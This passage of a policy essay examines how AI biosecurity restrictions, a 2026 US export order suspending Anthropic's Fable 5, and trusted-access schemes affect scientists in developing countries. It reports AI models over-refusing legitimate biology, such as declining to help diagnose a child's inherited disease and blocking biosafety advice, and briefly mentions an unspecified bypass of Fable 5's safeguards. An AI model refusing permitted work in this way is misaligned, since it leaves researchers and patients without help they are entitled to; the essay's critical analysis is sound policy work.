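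When developers leave data out of a model's training, no one can grant a scientist an exception afterwards. Marshall and colleagues recommend keeping the most dangerous topics out of training data, in addition to refusing questions about them. Similar proposals cover biological AI models. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) consider how to govern the data these models learn from in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. If a developer leaves out data on a family of viruses, the model may be poor at predicting how any virus in that family will evolve, even when a verified scientist uses it.

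The developer or the owner of the data decides whether to leave viruses out of a model's training data, usually because of weapons risk. The loss would be greatest where the omitted viruses circulate. For now this loss is only feared, and refusal benchmarks cannot detect it because they record whether a model answers, not what was left out of its training. A model may also do badly on a local pathogen because few laboratories have sequenced it, in which case more funding for sequencing would help more than changing the rules.

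### The June 2026 withdrawal

The clearest case of people abroad losing a model on security grounds began on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that day, including Americans, and left its other models running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

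Fortune (2026) reported that British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The shutdown led to calls in India for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and for wider use of open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

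Biologists probably lost less than these reactions suggest. Fable 5 was blocking almost all biology at the time, so they mainly lost help with programming, writing and other general work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but only a select group had access to it.

The government restored access in stages, starting with some American users. In late June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies in the United States, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. During this period it also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

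The government did not publish the order, so the reason for it is still partly unclear. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the bypass had exposed a few minor software flaws. Nothing in that account concerns biology or chemistry, but the legal power for the order most likely came from the law on weapons of mass destruction. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the law and policy journal Just Security explains that the Commerce Department may send a company a private letter telling it to seek a licence for activity that could contribute to such weapons. The department had often used these letters to control sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one so broadly.

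The government may have had other motives. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. Bove reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

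Critics of export controls can fairly say that a power meant for weapons of mass destruction was used to cut the whole world off from a general-purpose tool within hours, over what seems to have been a dispute about software security. The case is weaker evidence of discrimination against developing countries, because British hospitals lost access along with Indian start-ups and the order gave rich allies no exemption. It does show that a laboratory abroad can lose access to a model overnight because of a decision in which its own government has no say.

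### Where money and machines matter more

If every company switched off its safety filters, a virologist with a subscription but no institutional agreement would benefit at once, while a laboratory without reliable internet or money for a subscription would gain nothing.

Permissive models are already free to download. DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused hardly anything in BioTIER, is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Even the strictest open-weight model in the test refused fewer than half of the riskier prompts. SecureBio estimates that the leading closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability. A scientist refused by one company's model can therefore often get an answer from a slightly less capable one, if the laboratory has the computers to run it or can pay someone else to do so. A laboratory that can do neither is limited more by its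 lack of computing power than by refusals.

Some cost barriers are small enough for companies to remove. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* offers 10,000 scientists around the world a year of free standard access, which normally costs $20 a month per person, once the company has verified the head of the research group. This would help someone like the Taiwanese virologist pay for access, but it would not lift Fable's block on virology. Even free AI advice is also of limited use to a laboratory that cannot get the reagents for an experiment, a problem Richard Lennane described as routine in many developing countries.

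All this depends on open-weight models staying available. If a ban on weapons assistance also stopped developers from releasing capable open-weight models, scientists without verified status would lose their main alternative to filtered models, and safety rules would account for much more of the gap than they do now.

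## Do restrictions on AI also protect developing countries?

A virologist in Kampala loses useful help when an AI company refuses questions about viruses. But if somebody used an AI system to make a dangerous new virus, people in Kampala could catch it wherever it was released. Supporters of restrictions therefore argue that they also serve developing countries' own interests. A California company's limit on a user in Europe may protect a village in Uganda, and it may matter more there because local clinics could do less once the virus arrived.

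The evidence that weak health systems would suffer badly is fairly good. There is much less evidence that restrictions would prevent an attack.

### How well African countries could respond

For the Africa Health Security Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), researchers scored all 54 African countries on 190 questions about preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks. The average was 41.5 out of 100, up from 32.4 in 2021, and 52 countries had improved by at least a point. The weakest scores are in areas that would matter a great deal in a deliberate attack. The table adds a figure for emergency delivery from NTI's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared*. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that helped to lead the work on the index.)

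| Capacity | African average, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Testing and approving vaccines, drugs and diagnostics | 56.5 |
| Delivering them in an emergency | 20.7 |
| Biosafety, or preventing laboratory accidents | 18.2 |
| Biosecurity, or keeping dangerous materials from misuse | 14.9 |
| Oversight of dual-use research | 1.9 |

To respond to an engineered outbreak, a country would have to notice an unfamiliar disease, identify it and get treatment to patients. Central Africa's average score for detection and reporting is 26.7, about half that of southern, western or eastern Africa, because it has few diagnostic laboratories and samples reach them slowly. In May 2026, as Ebola spread in the region, Nigerian virologist Oyewale Tomori argued in allAfrica's *Why Africa* that the continent and the world remain dangerously unprepared for a pandemic. Only 22% of African countries have a public plan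 for a surge in medical supplies. During COVID-19, African countries could not get vaccines, drugs and tests quickly, and they might wait even longer for products against a new pathogen.

These scores measure capacity and don't predict deaths. The Africa Health Security Index reports that most countries that entered the COVID-19 pandemic with strong capacity had lower death rates, but that public trust and political will also made a large difference. Africa's young population probably spared it many COVID-19 deaths, but might not do so in another pandemic. The researchers finished collecting data in January 2026, so the scores may not fully reflect recent cuts in American and European aid.

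The argument is also stronger for biological weapons than for the other weapons a ban would cover. A nerve agent can kill many people at the site of release, but it does not spread from person to person across a continent.

### Viruses designed with AI

In his 7 December message to BWC members, Guterres also warned that new tools, including AI, are making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", Hürriyet Daily News reported. Other recent warnings refer to the AI-designed viruses that Lewis wrote about, which infect only bacteria.

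In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues describe using AI to design new viruses that kill bacteria. They used two genome language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The models, trained on the genomes of more than two million bacteria-killing viruses, wrote complete genomes for new ones, using a well-studied virus called ΦX174 as the template. Of the nearly 300 candidates, sixteen worked in the laboratory, and they could kill strains of E. coli that had become resistant to ΦX174.

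A success rate of about 5% is impressive for whole genomes, in which one bad mutation can ruin the result. But these are among the simplest viruses, and skilled scientists had to build and test each design. The experiment does not show that anyone can design a virus that spreads among people.

The researchers deliberately used models whose training data left out viruses that infect humans. In *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, Kovac quotes Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University. They commend the exclusion of these viruses but warn that someone could partly undo this safeguard by training the models further on data about dangerous viruses. They say how easy that would be is an open question, and they want new oversight, possibly involving the World Health Organization.

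A ban on all work of this kind would also keep a possible treatment for antibiotic-resistant infections from the countries it was meant to protect.

### How much help an attacker would get

The ΦX174 experiment involved experts, so it provides little evidence about how much AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices working in a real laboratory, reported in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

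This result is reassuring about the models and people tested. But the trial by Hong and colleagues did not show how much the same help would add for a trained biologist, who can already do the laboratory work but may lack a particular design. It also did not test specialised biological AI models, or the planning and purchasing that an attack would require. A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, and it could not include later models.

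AI developers have reached more worrying conclusions about their later models, as Anthropic did about Fable 5 in June. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached its threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

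A company may treat a model as dangerous only out of caution, so these decisions do not measure uplift as a trial does. But the models had improved a great deal since mid-2025, and the result from Hong and colleagues may no longer hold. Repeating their trial with late-2026 models, and with some trained biologists, would give better evidence than either the old trial or the companies' judgements.

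### An immediate loss for an uncertain benefit

Someone who accepts all this can still object that scientists lose access now, while the protection may never matter. One way to compare the two is to estimate how much protection a country would need to make up for the lost access. Let *H* be the harm an engineered epidemic would do to the country, *L* the yearly loss from restricting its scientists' access to AI help, and *r* the amount by which restrictions reduce the yearly chance of such an epidemic. The country gains if *r* × *H* is greater than *L*, or equivalently, if *r* is greater than *L*/*H*.

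With invented figures:

| Country and filter | Cost of an epidemic (*H*) | Yearly loss of AI help (*L*) | Reduction in yearly risk needed (*L*/*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong health system, broad filter | $10 billion | $10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Weak health system, broad filter | $20 billion | $10 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Weak health system, narrow filter | $20 billion | $2 million | 1 in 10,000 |

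In this example, the more vulnerable country has reason to accept restrictions that reduce the risk by only half as much. This illustrates the security argument for restrictions, which is reasonable because governments often pay for protection against disasters that may never come. But nobody knows the real value of *r*. If AI gives attackers little extra capability, *r* is close to zero and even a restriction with minor drawbacks may not be worthwhile.

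The table also leaves out how AI can reduce *H*, by helping a health ministry spot an outbreak early or a laboratory develop a test. Restrictions that block this work make epidemics more harmful, including natural ones, which are far more likely than deliberate ones. A country with a weak health system therefore has reason to want both limits on AI help with weapons and better AI tools.

A narrow filter would serve both interests. Hospitals lose nothing when a model refuses to explain how to evade DNA order screening. But patients may suffer if it refuses to help diagnose a child's inherited disease, as Fable 5 did before its August update, and such a refusal has no obvious safety benefit. Narrowing the filter could let some dangerous questions through, but *r* would have to fall by more than four-fifths before the narrow filter in the table gave less protection per dollar lost than the broad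 one.

The risk of laboratory accidents complicates the case for access. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that AI may draw more people into ambitious biological work, including in laboratories with few resources and no biosafety capacity. An accident in such a laboratory would threaten people nearby first. In Africa, the number of countries with a biosafety agency rose from one in 2021 to 12 in 2026, but laboratories are expanding faster than the rules for them. Only eight African countries keep track of where dangerous pathogens are held.

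GovAI recommends stronger biosafety alongside the expansion, so the warning does not support keeping these laboratories away from AI. Crude filters could make accidents more likely by blocking the biosafety advice that new laboratories need. In the BioTIER tests, the strictest models' mistaken refusals clustered in subjects that included biosafety.

### What open-weight models do to a restriction

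A company can filter only the requests that pass through its own computers, so it cannot filter requests from people who run an open-weight model themselves. Those people can also train the model further so that it refuses less often, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

If Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can use an open model or wait for open models to catch up, which SecureBio estimates takes about four months. Restrictions on closed models therefore reduce the risk only where those models can do something dangerous that open ones cannot. If an open model is already good enough for the attacker's purpose, the restriction hinders honest scientists and gives them almost no protection.

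Defenders of restrictions can reply that a delay is useful. The estimated four months gives developers and governments time to learn what a new model can do before everyone has it, and an attacker with a weaker model may fail. The estimate concerns general capability, and the gap in biology could be wider or narrower. But four months is far too short to build a vaccine factory or train a country's epidemiologists, so the delay helps developing countries only if somebody uses it to prepare defences that will also reach them.

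Governments could close the gap by extending a ban to open-weight models. This would hinder unverified scientists, and it would need China's agreement because Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models. Governments would also have to look beyond the largest models. NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* points out that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to biological risk, so a small specialised model may need more attention than a large chatbot.

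Others would add safeguards that work whichever model the attacker uses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layered defences, and Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* identifies several points where risk can be reduced, including synthetic DNA screening and outbreak surveillance. A person who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it, and will often need to order DNA. Suppliers can check each order against the sequences of known pathogens and toxins.

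At least seven African countries have an active market in synthetic DNA, but none of the continent's 54 countries legally requires orders to be screened against a list of dangerous sequences. Such a law would give a government some protection that does not depend on an AI company in California. Screening could still miss a newly designed sequence that resembles nothing on the list, and it would cause some delays for legitimate virologists. Disease surveillance also detects natural outbreaks, so it is worth its cost even if no attack ever comes.

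### Who sets the limits

People in developing countries would bear much of the risk from an engineered epidemic, but have had little say in what AI systems may answer. Anthropic designed Fable's filter, and the US government decided on its own to suspend the model in June. Even in the BWC, where every member has a voice, many delegations have too few people to follow all the talks, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

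This is a fair complaint about how the limits came about, but it doesn't show that they are harmful, because a rule can protect people who had no say in it. If consent matters, it matters just as much when a company releases a powerful model without safeguards and without asking people in Kinshasa whether they accept the risk.

The complaint is stronger as a prediction that rules will be badly designed. Officials and engineers who never work with tuberculosis may not notice that their filter treats the topic as suspicious, and they will not suffer the consequences. The people affected would probably notice the mistake immediately.

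NTI urges governments in the Global South to press for risk assessments and regulation in the countries where companies build the models, while making sure that the rules do not hold back health care. This is realistic, because those countries have the power to regulate the companies. But of the 141 Global South countries NTI's researchers assessed, only 27% had a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies dealt with biosecurity. The share has probably risen, since the count seems to predate the Paris AI summit of February 2025. A government with no policy on the subject, and perhaps one diplomat covering several treaties in Geneva, will still struggle to press for such measures in Washington or Beijing.

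### What specialists from developing countries recommend

Scientists from all five of the UN's regional groups discussed AI and the BWC in Trieste, Italy, in February 2024. The meeting, a trial run for the treaty's proposed science mechanism, had 38 participants from 32 countries. Its vice-chairs included Peter Ahabwe of Uganda and Neela Badrie of Trinidad and Tobago, and its rapporteurs included scientists from Iran and Argentina.

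The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports that the participants worried about misuse and thought AI protein design, which could produce toxins as well as drugs, was already relevant to the treaty. They also noted that nobody had reported an attempt to develop a weapon with AI, and that turning a digital design into a weapon takes a laboratory and skilled people. But they also worried that controlled access might limit cooperation and beneficial uses, that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and that the attention to AI might distract governments from likelier biological threats.

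The scientists made no recommendations, so the exercise does not show that they supported restrictions. The organisers had also chosen whom to invite. But it does show that scientists from Uganda, Iran and Argentina could discuss the dangers with American and Swiss colleagues and agree on an account of them, which diplomats from the same countries have often failed to do.

Geoffrey Otim, the Ugandan founder of the network SynBio Africa, has gone further. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, he asks BWC members to consider a safety framework for AI systems that design biological materials. Countries would agree on:

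- safety filters and the "red zones" that no system should enter;
- levels of access that depend on the risk;
- guidelines on developers' responsibilities, and what auditors should expect of them.

Otim wants the framework to include help with skills and capacity, so that people in the Global South can use beneficial AI tools with safeguards in place. He treats access as part of the safety rule, whereas China and its critics usually treat access and security as competing claims. A common standard might also spare scientists from learning what each company's AI tools refuse to do.

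Otim's one-paragraph proposal leaves open the hardest decisions, including who would define the red zones and who would audit companies under a treaty that has no inspectors. If BWC members wrote the definitions by consensus, they could take years while the models changed every few months. If companies or a few governments wrote them, the framework would face the complaint about who sets the limits.

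On the same panel, the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson recommended extending voluntary codes of conduct to AI engineers. She based the idea on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which Chinese scientists helped write for laboratory workers. Such a code would not bar anyone from using an AI model, but it would do little to stop someone who ignored it.

South Africa has particular reason to take biological weapons seriously because its apartheid government ran a secret chemical and biological weapons programme called Project Coast. James, Beng and Uhlig (2026) argue in *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* that the country has since rebuilt its biosecurity around peace, but that new threats require stronger national and regional governance. South Africa's biosecurity score in the African index rose from 6 to 54 in five years, so a developing country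 can strengthen its safeguards quickly when its government makes them a priority.

These views come mostly from Africa, and there is less evidence of what specialists in Asia and Latin America want. Biosecurity specialists are also more likely than crop scientists or doctors to favour safeguards. But the concern extends beyond specialists. President Cyril Ramaphosa warned in September 2026 that AI could help people develop biological weapons, and called for protective measures, according to Sputnik International's *South African President Warns of Dangers of Using AI* (2026). His government had also supported every part of China's 2024 resolution on peaceful uses.

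## How would trusted access work for a laboratory in a developing country?

Geoffrey Otim's proposal to BWC members included levels of access that depend on risk. Others have worked out in more detail how such levels could work, and AI companies already run their own versions.

The steps for getting trusted access are much the same everywhere. Someone judges how much a tool could help a weapon-maker and assigns the tool to a tier. Each tier has its own checks on the user and usually on the user's institution. An applicant who passes gets an account or a copy of the model. The host, the company or institute whose computers run the model, may then monitor how the applicant uses it. An applicant who loses access should be able to appeal, but often can't.

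A hypothetical applicant shows where the steps could go wrong. A health ministry's virology laboratory in a low-income country has 12 scientists and wants an AI model that predicts whether mutations in a local virus will make existing antibody treatments fail. Its scientists use personal email addresses because the ministry's server often breaks down. They have published little, have no formal biosafety committee, and are funded by the ministry rather than by research grants. The work is legitimate, but the same predictions could interest someone who wanted treatments to fail, so a responsible host would want to check who is asking.

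### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, divide biological AI models and similar tools into four risk levels. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at level 1. A model that learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and whose developers checked it against new laboratory data, belongs at level 4. The checks depend on the level and on whether the user downloads the model or sends requests to the host's computers:

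| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

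The second column is stricter because the host cannot control a downloaded copy, but can notice unusual patterns of use when it runs the model itself.

The laboratory's model would probably be at level 4. To use it on the host's computers, the scientists would have to show that they work for a relevant institution and belong to the scientific community, and confirm their identities by video call or government document. They would have little of the usual evidence, such as an institutional email address, publications and conference papers. But Carter and Butchello let a host accept a "reasonable explanation" where such evidence is missing, so a patient reviewer could admit them.

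To download the model, the laboratory would have to show that it had a particular project, for example through funding documents and a conversation with a second person at the institution. A letter from the ministry might be enough. The laboratory may not want a copy, since running one would require powerful computers. Using the model remotely would avoid that expense, but would require a steady internet connection and let a foreign host see the laboratory's work.

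Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to make the decision. This approach is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. Carter and Butchello recommend that hosts use transparent and consistent criteria, but they do not recommend an appeals process.

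Even after passing these checks, the laboratory could have trouble buying synthetic DNA. Suppliers often require a biosafety officer's signature on orders for sequences that resemble a pathogen's, and the laboratory has no biosafety officer.

### Know Your Scientist

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, start from a technical problem: software cannot reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. They would rather check the person who designs it, much as banks must identify their customers and look out for suspicious payments. Their proposal has three parts:

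- A research institution vouches for each scientist and takes responsibility for the vetting.
- The host compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and can freeze a suspicious output until someone has reviewed it.
- The host watches each user's activity over time for signs that it doesn't match the declared purpose.

If the model produced sequences that resemble influenza, a scientist who had declared an interest in flu vaccines could continue after a review, while one who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would face more questions. A person, not the software, would decide whether to suspend anyone.

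For a researcher at a large American university, this might mean one extra form. The hypothetical laboratory would probably fail at the first part, where each host decides which institutions to trust. It has no biosafety committee, federally funded research, record of compliance or existing relationship with the host, all of which Feldman and colleagues suggest as evidence.

A foreign university could sponsor the laboratory's scientists as collaborators. It would have to oversee their work, and any misuse would damage its standing with hosts, so a cautious university might decline to avoid the trouble. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, so the university's reluctance to do paperwork could count against the laboratory.

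They also want hosts to share lists of users they have removed, so that an attacker cannot move from one host to the next. This makes sense for real attackers, but a user banned by mistake would lose access to other hosts just as quickly. They let each host decide how appeals work and how long reviews may take.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Science* in February 2026 would govern the data used to train AI models. The five levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, are modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and each adds controls to those of the level below. Most biological data would stay open. The controls would apply mainly to new data on viruses, especially measurements that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how it escapes immunity. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University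 of Virginia academic, compares the proposal with NTI's.

There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The protein model ESM3 did much worse on virus-related tasks when its developers left viral proteins out of its training, and the genome model Evo 2 showed a similar decline. But this also makes a model less useful to the laboratory, which needs it for these tasks.

Under this proposal, the laboratory could use a finished model without proving anything, but it would have to apply for restricted data to train or adapt a model itself. It would also produce such data. If its scientists measured which mutations let a pathogen evade an antibody, their results might fall under one of the higher levels, and they might have to store them securely and check everyone who asked for them. Neither NTI's framework nor Know Your Scientist gives a poor laboratory this gatekeeping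 role. The laboratory would gain some control over who uses its work, but it would need money for security, and in an outbreak it would face pressure to share the data widely and immediately.

The Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, doubts that universities will adopt NTI's approach, even though their researchers build many of the newest models. Committees reward scientists for releasing models openly and seldom give credit for controlled release. If the academic is right, both the laboratory and an attacker may be able to download what they need without asking anyone.

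### What AI companies offer in late 2026

The companies' programmes resemble Know Your Scientist more than NTI's framework, because companies mostly deal with institutions and rely on them to supervise their staff. OpenAI has separate applications for biology and cybersecurity, and biology research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI's contract terms also require the customer to name someone who monitors insider threats and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If misuse leads to claims by third parties, the customer must pay, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

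The hypothetical laboratory could perhaps manage that. Its director could be the named person, and the exception for governments might spare it a liability it couldn't afford. It would be harder for a team of twelve to separate the duties of staff with special privileges, which is another expected control.

A more promising route might be the programme OpenAI announced in May 2026 in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. It gives vetted developers and American government partners access to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI covers the full cost for verified academic, non-profit and government laboratories and small biotechnology companies, according to *OpenAI Opens Free Access to GPT-Rosalind Biodefense Model* (2026). A public virology laboratory in any country fits that description. Early partners included two American laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and the Johns Hopkins Applied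 Physics Laboratory, and the international vaccine coalition CEPI, as Developments Today reported in *OpenAI moves a specialized life sciences model into public-interest use*. In October OpenAI added sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories, as described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that block less biology work. Its cybersecurity program is more elaborate. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. The company's public models block most cybersecurity work, so a team that defends a hospital network has good reason to apply.

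| Programme | What it gives | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Main models for biological research | Organisations with a suitable mission |
| OpenAI, special access for life science | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Selected institutions with service agreements |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | GPT-Rosalind for work on biological threats | Vetted developers and US government partners |
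| OpenAI, Rosalind Academic Plan | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind | Eligible academic laboratories |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Advanced models with looser biology safeguards | Life-science professionals |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Advanced models with looser cyber safeguards | Qualifying security professionals |

Some of the strongest tools go first to the companies' home government. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams through an Amazon cloud service for US government work, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). A health ministry in Africa has similar networks to defend, but it would have to apply through the general programme.

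Figures on who has been admitted are scarce. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) highlights 20 partners from around the world and mentions support for hundreds of projects. Most of that support is free credits and cheaper subscriptions, which do not loosen any safeguards. We would need the number of applications, admissions and refusals for each country to judge whether laboratories in poorer countries pass the checks. Companies could publish those totals without revealing how they detect misuse.

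### Where the application could fail

A laboratory that would probably pass any one check may still be unlikely to pass them all. If it had an 80% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it would have about a 33% chance of passing all five. Removing one check would raise that to 41%.

If a laboratory has no sponsor, a regional body such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention or a network of national laboratories could visit it once and then vouch for it to every host. The regional body's staff would know that a ministry laboratory can be genuine even if it has no website.

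Vouching creates a security risk because an attacker would look for the most careless or corruptible vouching body, and one bad decision would open several companies' models at once. Feldman and colleagues would deter carelessness by withdrawing trust from an institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users. That works badly when one body vouches for a whole region, because every honest laboratory there would lose access too. The threat of withdrawal would be more believable if each region had two or three vouching bodies. Hosts could also accept regional vouching for remote use and keep stricter checks for downloads.

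Documents could also be an obstacle. Anthropic asks organisations for a legal name, address and business registration number, plus a representative's physical photo identification, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. It does not accept photocopies, digital identity cards or temporary paper ones. The company uses these checks for several purposes, and if it applied them to this laboratory, the application could stall at the start. A laboratory set up by ministerial order may never have registered as a business, and a scientist whose permanent card is months late may have only a temporary paper one.

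A host could publish a list of acceptable substitute documents for each country, such as the official notice that created the laboratory. Every new type of document gives forgers another target, and reviewers in California will be worse at spotting a fake from a country they don't know. Having a person telephone the ministry on a publicly listed number would remove some of the added risk, but it would take staff time.

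Sanctions screening can stop the laboratory because it or one of its scientists is on a list, or because a scientist shares a name with a listed person. Feldman and colleagues would exclude anyone on certain American lists, including the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and the Commerce Department's Entity List. They prefer fixed lists to subjective judgements of trustworthiness, which protects applicants from a reviewer's prejudice. Comparing dates of birth and having someone review each match within a few days would fix mistaken matches with almost no loss of security.

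Trusted access is much harder to arrange if the whole country is under sanctions, because a company cannot waive the law. The US government would have to exempt public-health research. That would be risky, because a government under sanctions may be running a weapons programme, possibly with the help of its public laboratories. A narrow exemption for diagnosis and treatment, limited to remote use with close monitoring, would reduce the risk but not remove it.

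Cost looks easier to deal with. Anthropic offers scientists free standard accounts, with five times the usage available for $15 a month (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). A laboratory with 12 scientists would pay $2,160 a year for the higher usage. Accounts already on the offer would normally keep their price for the rest of the year, but Anthropic may end the offer at any time, so a laboratory can't plan a five-year project around it. Longer commitments, or payment by a research funder, would add little security risk as long as the identity checks stayed in place.

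The host's cost of reviewing applications could matter more, because applications from unfamiliar institutions take longer to examine. A host with too few reviewers will be tempted to accept the institutions it recognises and leave the rest waiting. Carter and Butchello want funders to help pay for hosting and for new access platforms. Funding reviewers who know the relevant languages and institutions would probably improve security as well as access.

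The laboratory may also be refused, or suspended later, without learning why. OpenAI can suspend biology access "in its sole discretion", and Anthropic calls its decisions on free research credits "final and binding". Anthropic does offer an appeal form for users who think it wrongly banned their accounts, and a help form for those who cannot complete identity verification. These forms are useful, but the company is still reviewing complaints about its own decisions.

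Published criteria, a reason for each refusal, a deadline for decisions and a second reviewer for appeals would all help. An attacker could use detailed reasons to work out what to change in the next application. The host could limit this risk by giving only the category of the problem, such as "we could not confirm your employer", without revealing how it detects suspicious behaviour. An appeal need not delay an urgent suspension, because the host could cut off access first and hear the laboratory's case within a week.

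### CEPI's engine and the Nairobi workshop

CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds vaccine development and has to think about laboratories in developing countries because it wants them as users. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes its plan for an AI platform that would help with everything from tracking a new pathogen to designing a vaccine and submitting it to regulators. AI agents would plan and carry out many of the steps. The plan is similar to NTI's framework, which Carter co-wrote; Carter also advises CEPI on biosecurity. Users would face stricter checks for riskier data and tools. CEPI also wants an automated agent to monitor the system for signs of misuse.

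In March 2026 CEPI and the World Health Organization's Africa office held a workshop in Nairobi on the engine and other AI tools for pandemics. Participants wanted decisions about which users to trust and which institutions are legitimate to depend on context and respect equitable access. They also wanted the bodies overseeing those decisions to be representative, transparent and trusted.

CEPI intends to set "clear, objective criteria" in advance for every level of access, which is slightly at odds with a request for decisions that depend on context. A rule that every applicant needs a biosafety committee would be objective, but it would exclude the hypothetical laboratory. CEPI could meet both aims by requiring every applicant to show who supervises its work with dangerous viruses, and accepting a committee in one country and a ministry inspector in another.

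An outbreak would severely test any of these designs. Suppose the laboratory has permission to study one virus and a different one starts killing people nearby. Its scientists would suddenly send many urgent requests about a pathogen they had never mentioned. Under Know Your Scientist, that kind of change triggers a review and may freeze the results. OpenAI's contract limits customers to the activities in their approved application, so the laboratory might have to amend its application before it could use the model on the new virus.

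A host could let laboratories register outbreak response as a purpose in advance and promise to review any new request within a day. An attacker might then invent an emergency or exploit a real one, but the host could at least ask the health ministry or the World Health Organization whether the outbreak existed. CEPI says it wants responsible users to have access, especially in emergencies, but it has only begun to build the engine, so nobody yet knows how quickly it would admit them.

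### A right or a favour

Article X of the BWC gives members a right to take part in peaceful scientific exchange. A critic of trusted access can object that it turns this right into a favour from a private company. The laboratory would depend on a contract that OpenAI can change by posting new terms on its website. Feldman and colleagues describe access to biological AI tools as "a privilege, not a right" under their own design.

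Defenders of trusted access can reply that the alternative may be no access at all. In August, Anthropic was still sending Fable 5 users' virology questions to a less capable model, but it promised researchers a trusted route to its best tools. A virologist who is admitted through such a route is better off, because without it a company that feared misuse would probably have kept the block for everyone.

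The reply is weaker for models that scientists can already download. Under NTI's framework, developers would withhold full copies of anything above the lowest risk level from people who fail the checks. For the laboratory, a new check on a model it can already download would be a loss. A developing country could therefore reasonably welcome the procedure where it widens access to a tool and resist it where it narrows access.

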